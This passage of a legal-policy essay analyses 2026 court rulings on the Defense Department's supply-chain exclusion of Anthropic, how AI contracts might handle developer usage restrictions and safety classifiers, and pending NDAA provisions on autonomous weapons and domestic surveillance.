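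The courts also differ on due process. Lin saw no urgency, because the Department controlled when it would install any future model, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that speed was necessary. The D.C. Circuit's view of harmless error is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which the same court would not presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The best way to distinguish the cases is that the secretary had since considered Anthropic's response and rejected it, but an official who has publicly called a decision "final" is unlikely to reverse it three months later.

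Together, the rulings leave civilian agencies free to buy Claude, as GSA's expanded agreement in October shows, while the Department and its contractors remain under the section 4713 exclusion. It is unclear exactly how much of a contractor's business the exclusion covers. Attorneys at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for unrelated commercial work may not be legally required to stop, but it may stop anyway to avoid having to prove that the work is separate.

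### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

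The full court had apparently not ruled by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. That is a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings on speech also give the court reasons to rehear this case.

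In California, the government appealed the March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Lin's August decision has since made the appeal largely irrelevant, because a final injunction normally replaces a preliminary one. The government would have to get the August decision overturned to restore the section 3252 designation. The two sides do not appear to have announced a settlement.

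### What the rulings change for a drafter

Both courts accept that the Department may choose its vendors, so contract wording cannot make it keep buying from a developer whose usage limits it dislikes. A drafter can only help the Department end the contract in a more orderly way and make it harder to justify a response harsher than ending it.

A promise by the Department never to designate the developer would probably not help much. An agreements officer may lack authority to bind the secretary to such a promise, and courts are reluctant to find that the government has contracted away a national security power. A promise to pay for the consequences is more realistic. For example, the Department could agree to pay the developer's transition costs, up to a fixed sum that it obligates in advance, if it excludes the developer because of a restriction the Department accepted at signing.

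The agreement can also offer the Department a less intrusive measure in advance. It could let the Department keep a tested version of the model for 12 months after a replacement arrives, require notice of any planned change in what the model refuses, and provide for an orderly handover to another supplier. An official would find it harder to write that no less intrusive measure was available if the signed agreement contained one, although the majority required little of Hegseth on this point.

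The rulings also affect how a developer should conduct a dispute. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the First Amendment protects a company's criticism of the Department's AI policy but not its refusal to sign a term. A company that does both will have to prove which one the Department was punishing. The ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing their disputes, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. But Anthropic's successful speech claim in California was based on its public statements, so a developer that refuses quietly would have to rely mainly on the statutes and due process.

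The government now has a good reason to use section 4713 alone in the next dispute, because that statute has the broader definition and every challenge under it goes to the court that adopted that definition. Hegseth's successors could also avoid much of the evidence that hurt the government in California by giving notice first and keeping the dispute off social media.

### Developers that accept any lawful use but keep a safety stack

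The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about training may also apply to developers that accepted the contract term the Department wanted. CCIA, a technology trade association, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and adds to contractors' uncertainty.

OpenAI is the clearest test of the majority's definition. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but says it controls the classifiers around its model and can update them. Anthropic could influence the Department's use only through the next version of Claude, whereas OpenAI may be able to change a classifier while people are using the system. If an updated classifier began to block a lawful search for a suspect's phone records during an operation, OpenAI would have changed how the product operates and denied one of its functions.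 That would fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic's training did.

OpenAI could respond, as it could to a breach claim, that its safeguards are part of the system the Department agreed to buy. It could add that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, whereas OpenAI agreed to that term.

Those replies make a designation less likely but don't rule it out. The majority asked what a company does to the product, and the definition has no express exception for consent. The government's concern about secret changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights" would apply to any developer that trains its own models. Lin noted that many defense technology vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update, but her reading of section 3252 does not bind the D.C. Circuit on section 4713.

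The table shows whether different kinds of conduct would count as a risk under each of the three readings. Even if the conduct did count, the Department would still have to show that exclusion was necessary.

| Developer's conduct | Section 3252, as Lin read it | Section 4713, as the majority read it | Section 4713, as Henderson read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans a lawful use by contract and trains each new version | Not a risk | A risk, on facts like Anthropic's | Not a risk |
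| Accepts any lawful use but runs disclosed classifiers that block some lawful requests | Not a risk | Possibly a risk | Not a risk |
| Accepts any lawful use, then secretly trains the model to refuse some of it | Probably a risk | A risk | Probably a risk |
| Bans a lawful use by contract but gives the Department the weights and the right to retrain them | Not a risk | Harder to call a risk | Not a risk |

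The last row shows an awkward result of the majority's reasoning. A developer can reduce its legal exposure by giving up technical control and keeping only the contractual limit, which is the hardest kind to enforce. Keeping the classifiers gives it a better chance of stopping a prohibited use, but also gives the Department a better argument for excluding the developer.

Disclosure is the best protection for a developer that keeps its safety stack. The agreement should list the categories of requests that the stack may block, let the Department test each update on its own prompts before it takes effect, and include an override procedure for mistaken blocks. The Department could still object to a particular refusal, but it would struggle to call it a hidden change to the product.

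## Whether the limit belongs in a statute instead

A usage restriction in one developer's contract doesn't stop the Department from using another company's model for the same purpose. Congress could prohibit the use itself, and the prohibition would cover every model the Department runs, including one it builds or downloads without a vendor.

### Who should set the limits

The Department wants elected officials and the courts, not vendors, to set the limits on military power. Voters did not choose Amodei or Altman and cannot remove them. Vendor limits would also be hard to work with, because the Department has eight suppliers on its classified networks. If each wrote its own limits, an officer who switched models halfway through a task might break a contract by making the same request.

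The developers' best reply is that a company is not governing anyone when it declines to sell something, because the customer can buy elsewhere. A developer also knows more than Congress about where its model fails. That knowledge is a strong argument for letting developers set limits on weapons, since Anthropic's main objection there was that current models are unreliable. It is a weaker argument for mass surveillance, where Anthropic mostly feared a model that worked well. How much the government may learn from purchased records is a political question, and a company has no special authority to answer it because it trained a model. Anthropic may still refuse to take part, but its reason would be more a matter of conscience than of expertise.

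The Department's argument has a weakness too, because Congress has done little to define "lawful" here. The Department can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, and its lawyers approved the purchase of location data, so when these questions are left to the law, the Department often decides them itself. The Department can answer that Congress can close any gap it dislikes.

Tillipman argues that a contract is a poor substitute for public law, whichever side gets its way. It binds only the companies and officials who sign it, and they can rewrite it without public debate. She points to the surveillance language OpenAI added to its contract in March. Altman posted it on X after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and a user boycott had helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store. The administration is also cutting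 back the FAR, so even more depends on what each company negotiates.

The best answer to Tillipman is that contracts can be changed faster than statutes can be passed. OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance three days after its deal, while Congress has spent months on the subject without passing a prohibition. A developer that waited for Congress would have to sell without limits in the meantime, or not sell at all. But the parties to a contract could weaken its wording just as quickly, and might not announce it. Developers could also accept her argument and keep their contractual limits while Congress decides.

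### What is already law

Congress sets defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) and provides the money in a separate appropriations act. The latest NDAA, for fiscal 2026, became law on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe its main AI provisions and the earlier ones it builds on. On military use, they mostly require the Department to report and plan:

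- The Department must tell the defense committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice has to be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. (Fiscal 2026)
- It must report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. (Fiscal 2025)
- It must brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive. (Fiscal 2024)
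- It must develop a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027 and assess its major AI systems by January 2028. (Fiscal 2026)

None of these provisions prohibits a military use of AI. The assessments cover only "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year, so they would not cover a targeting tool for 40 analysts, no matter how dangerous its mistakes were.

### What the fiscal 2027 bills would add

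The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its fiscal 2027 bill on June 10, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that allows but regulates lethal autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

The bill keeps the directive's vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it somewhat more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if it fails. The weapon must also record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that these systems work in realistic conditions, though the Department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

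Most of this language comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also took substantial parts from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on June 4. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, so the bill has not been delayed by opposition to the idea of AI limits.

The Senate bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. A stand-alone bill by Kirsten Gillibrand (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to infer people's habits, movements, associations or routines. It has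 a separate definition for dossiers, watchlists and scores about a person. Such definitions would make it harder for the Department to argue that compiling a dossier isn't surveillance.

The House committee's version is less demanding than the Senate's, which would write a minimum standard into law. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House version would give the Department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to preserve commanders' responsibility for the use of force and include a way to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends it, but the Department would decide most of the substance. The Senate version doesn't mention the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether urgent waivers would still be possible.

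| Subject | Law in December 2026 | Proposed for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Reports to Congress on approvals, deployments, waivers and policy changes | Senate: required human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and testing. House: an updated policy within a year |
| Responsibility for lethal force | "Appropriate" human judgment, under the Department's own directive | Senate: "ultimate human responsibility" by statute. House: procedures to identify the responsible commanders |
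| Nuclear launch | No statutory ban on AI in these NDAA provisions | Senate: a ban on using AI for the decision to launch or detonate |
| Domestic surveillance | General law, such as the Fourth Amendment and FISA | Senate: a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US |
| AI contracts | A requirement to develop security rules for AI contractors | Senate: competition, protection of government data and easier switching between vendors |

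The proposals on AI contracts would do little for usage restrictions and might weaken the bargaining position of developers who want them. Section 1637 of the Senate bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), neither requires nor forbids such restrictions. It would bar vendors from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission, and it would require the Department to ensure that it can move its data, models and applications between vendors without unreasonable barriers. The second provision is sensible purchasing policy, but it would make each developer easier to replace.

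Both chambers also want the government to have wider rights in what contractors deliver. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that government-purpose rights, which allow every military use, would become the default. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, according to the committee's summary. The effect on commercial AI models may be small, since software does not currently count as technical data.

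### Where the bills stand

The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. The House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification, before sending the defense bill to the Senate.

The Senate's own bill had stalled a week earlier, on July 14, when a vote to begin considering it failed with 50 in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Such a vote needs 60 in favor to pass. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) likewise attributes the defeat to the Iran war.

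In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, was still urging lawmakers to put AI safeguards in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). By mid-November Republicans had only weeks before a Democratic majority took over, according to Brest's *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (2026). The appropriations bill was also unfinished. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was dated November 15.

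Neither fiscal 2027 bill appears to have become law by early December. Both expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the next Congress would have to introduce new ones. For now, a developer should treat the Senate's provisions as a guide to what Congress might accept and not rely on them for protection.

### How a new law would change an existing contract

The uses permitted by a contract for "all lawful purposes" change whenever the law does. If Congress bans a use, the contract stops permitting it on the day the ban takes effect, and permits it again if Congress repeals the ban. Neither change requires anyone to negotiate or sign anything.

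Suppose the Senate's surveillance ban becomes law as Bloomberg Law summarizes it and takes effect on July 1, 2027, and a later Congress repeals it on July 1, 2029. Suppose also that an office wants to use a model to track 12 Americans through phone records the Department bought, and that this would be legal without the ban.

| Contract | Before the ban | While the ban is in force | After the repeal |
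|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in early 2027 for "all lawful purposes" | Permitted | Illegal and outside the contract's permission | Permitted again |
| Signed in early 2027, with all references to law fixed at signing | Permitted | Illegal, but arguably not a breach | Permitted |
| Signed in 2028, with all references to law fixed at signing | Not yet signed | Illegal and a breach | Legal, but still a breach |
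| Signed in early 2027 with its own ban on tracking Americans | A breach | Illegal and a breach | Legal, but still a breach |

A clause that fixes the law as it stood at signing helps the developer only if that law is already strict. If Congress later bans a use, the Department must obey the statute, but a company that froze every legal reference in its contract may have no contractual claim based on the ban. Such a clause should therefore still let stricter rules apply. OpenAI's published clause may already do this in part. Even if the authorities it lists are frozen, as the company claims, its permission for "all lawful purposes" would narrow when Congress banned a use.

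If a classifier in OpenAI's safety stack blocked the search for the 12 people, the ban would also mean that the Department could no longer complain that OpenAI was preventing a lawful use.

An any-lawful-use contract would permit everything covered by an exception in the statute, even if the developer thought the exception too broad. For example, the ban, read literally, would stop a base from using AI to track someone who had climbed over its fence, so Congress would probably add an exception for base security. A developer with its own prohibition could keep a narrower exception.

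The Senate's weapons provisions could broaden the reach of OpenAI's limit on weapons, which applies only where law or policy "requires human control". The current directive arguably does not require it. If a statute required operators to be able to stop a weapon and take manual control, OpenAI would have a much better argument that its limit applied. The Department could still reply that being able to intervene is different from having to approve each target.

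Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons might expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review them. That makes sense for a technology that changes quickly. But if Congress missed the deadline, a contract that allows any lawful use would permit the restricted uses again without a vote or a signature. A spending ban in an appropriations act has a similar weakness, because it normally lasts only one fiscal year.

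### What a statute would leave to the contract

A statute can prohibit a use without requiring the Department to tell the developer when it breaks the rule. Under current law, notices of waivers go to congressional committees. The Senate bill would create a repository for AI failures and near misses, and would require large AI contractors to report certain security problems to the Department, which would have seven days to notify Congress. A developer that wants to know how the Department uses its model still has to negotiate for that information.

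The contract would also have to settle some questions about monitoring. The Senate bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they select targets, but the contract would have to say whether the developer's cleared staff may inspect them. The bill would also require annual briefings to Congress on GenAI.mil, including how much it is used for planning, acquisition, training and other areas. Lawmakers would learn what share of sessions were for planning, but not whether any of those sessions involved a prohibited target.

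A prohibition also needs someone who can enforce it. People under secret surveillance often cannot prove that it affects them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would certainly intercept their communications. A developer with a contractual ban avoids this problem because it can sue for breach. Congress can also put pressure on officials. The Senate bill would restrict travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael holds. Field notes that the bill often uses such restrictions to make officials meet set objectives. But lawmakers need to know about a violation before they can respond.

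The developer would also still need a suspension clause in the contract. A law against tracking Americans binds the Department, but it does not by itself allow a developer to suspend service when an office breaks it. The clause should specify whether a suspected violation is enough or whether a court or inspector has to confirm it.

Congress is also poorly suited to writing limits for particular models. If a developer finds that its newest model mistakes ambulances for military trucks in snow, it needs to restrict that use within days, but the Department's first required assessments of major systems are not due until 2028. A contract can tie a restriction to a tested weakness and lift it when a later version passes the test. Limits on mass surveillance need to be more permanent and cover every supplier, because a better model would make the problem worse.
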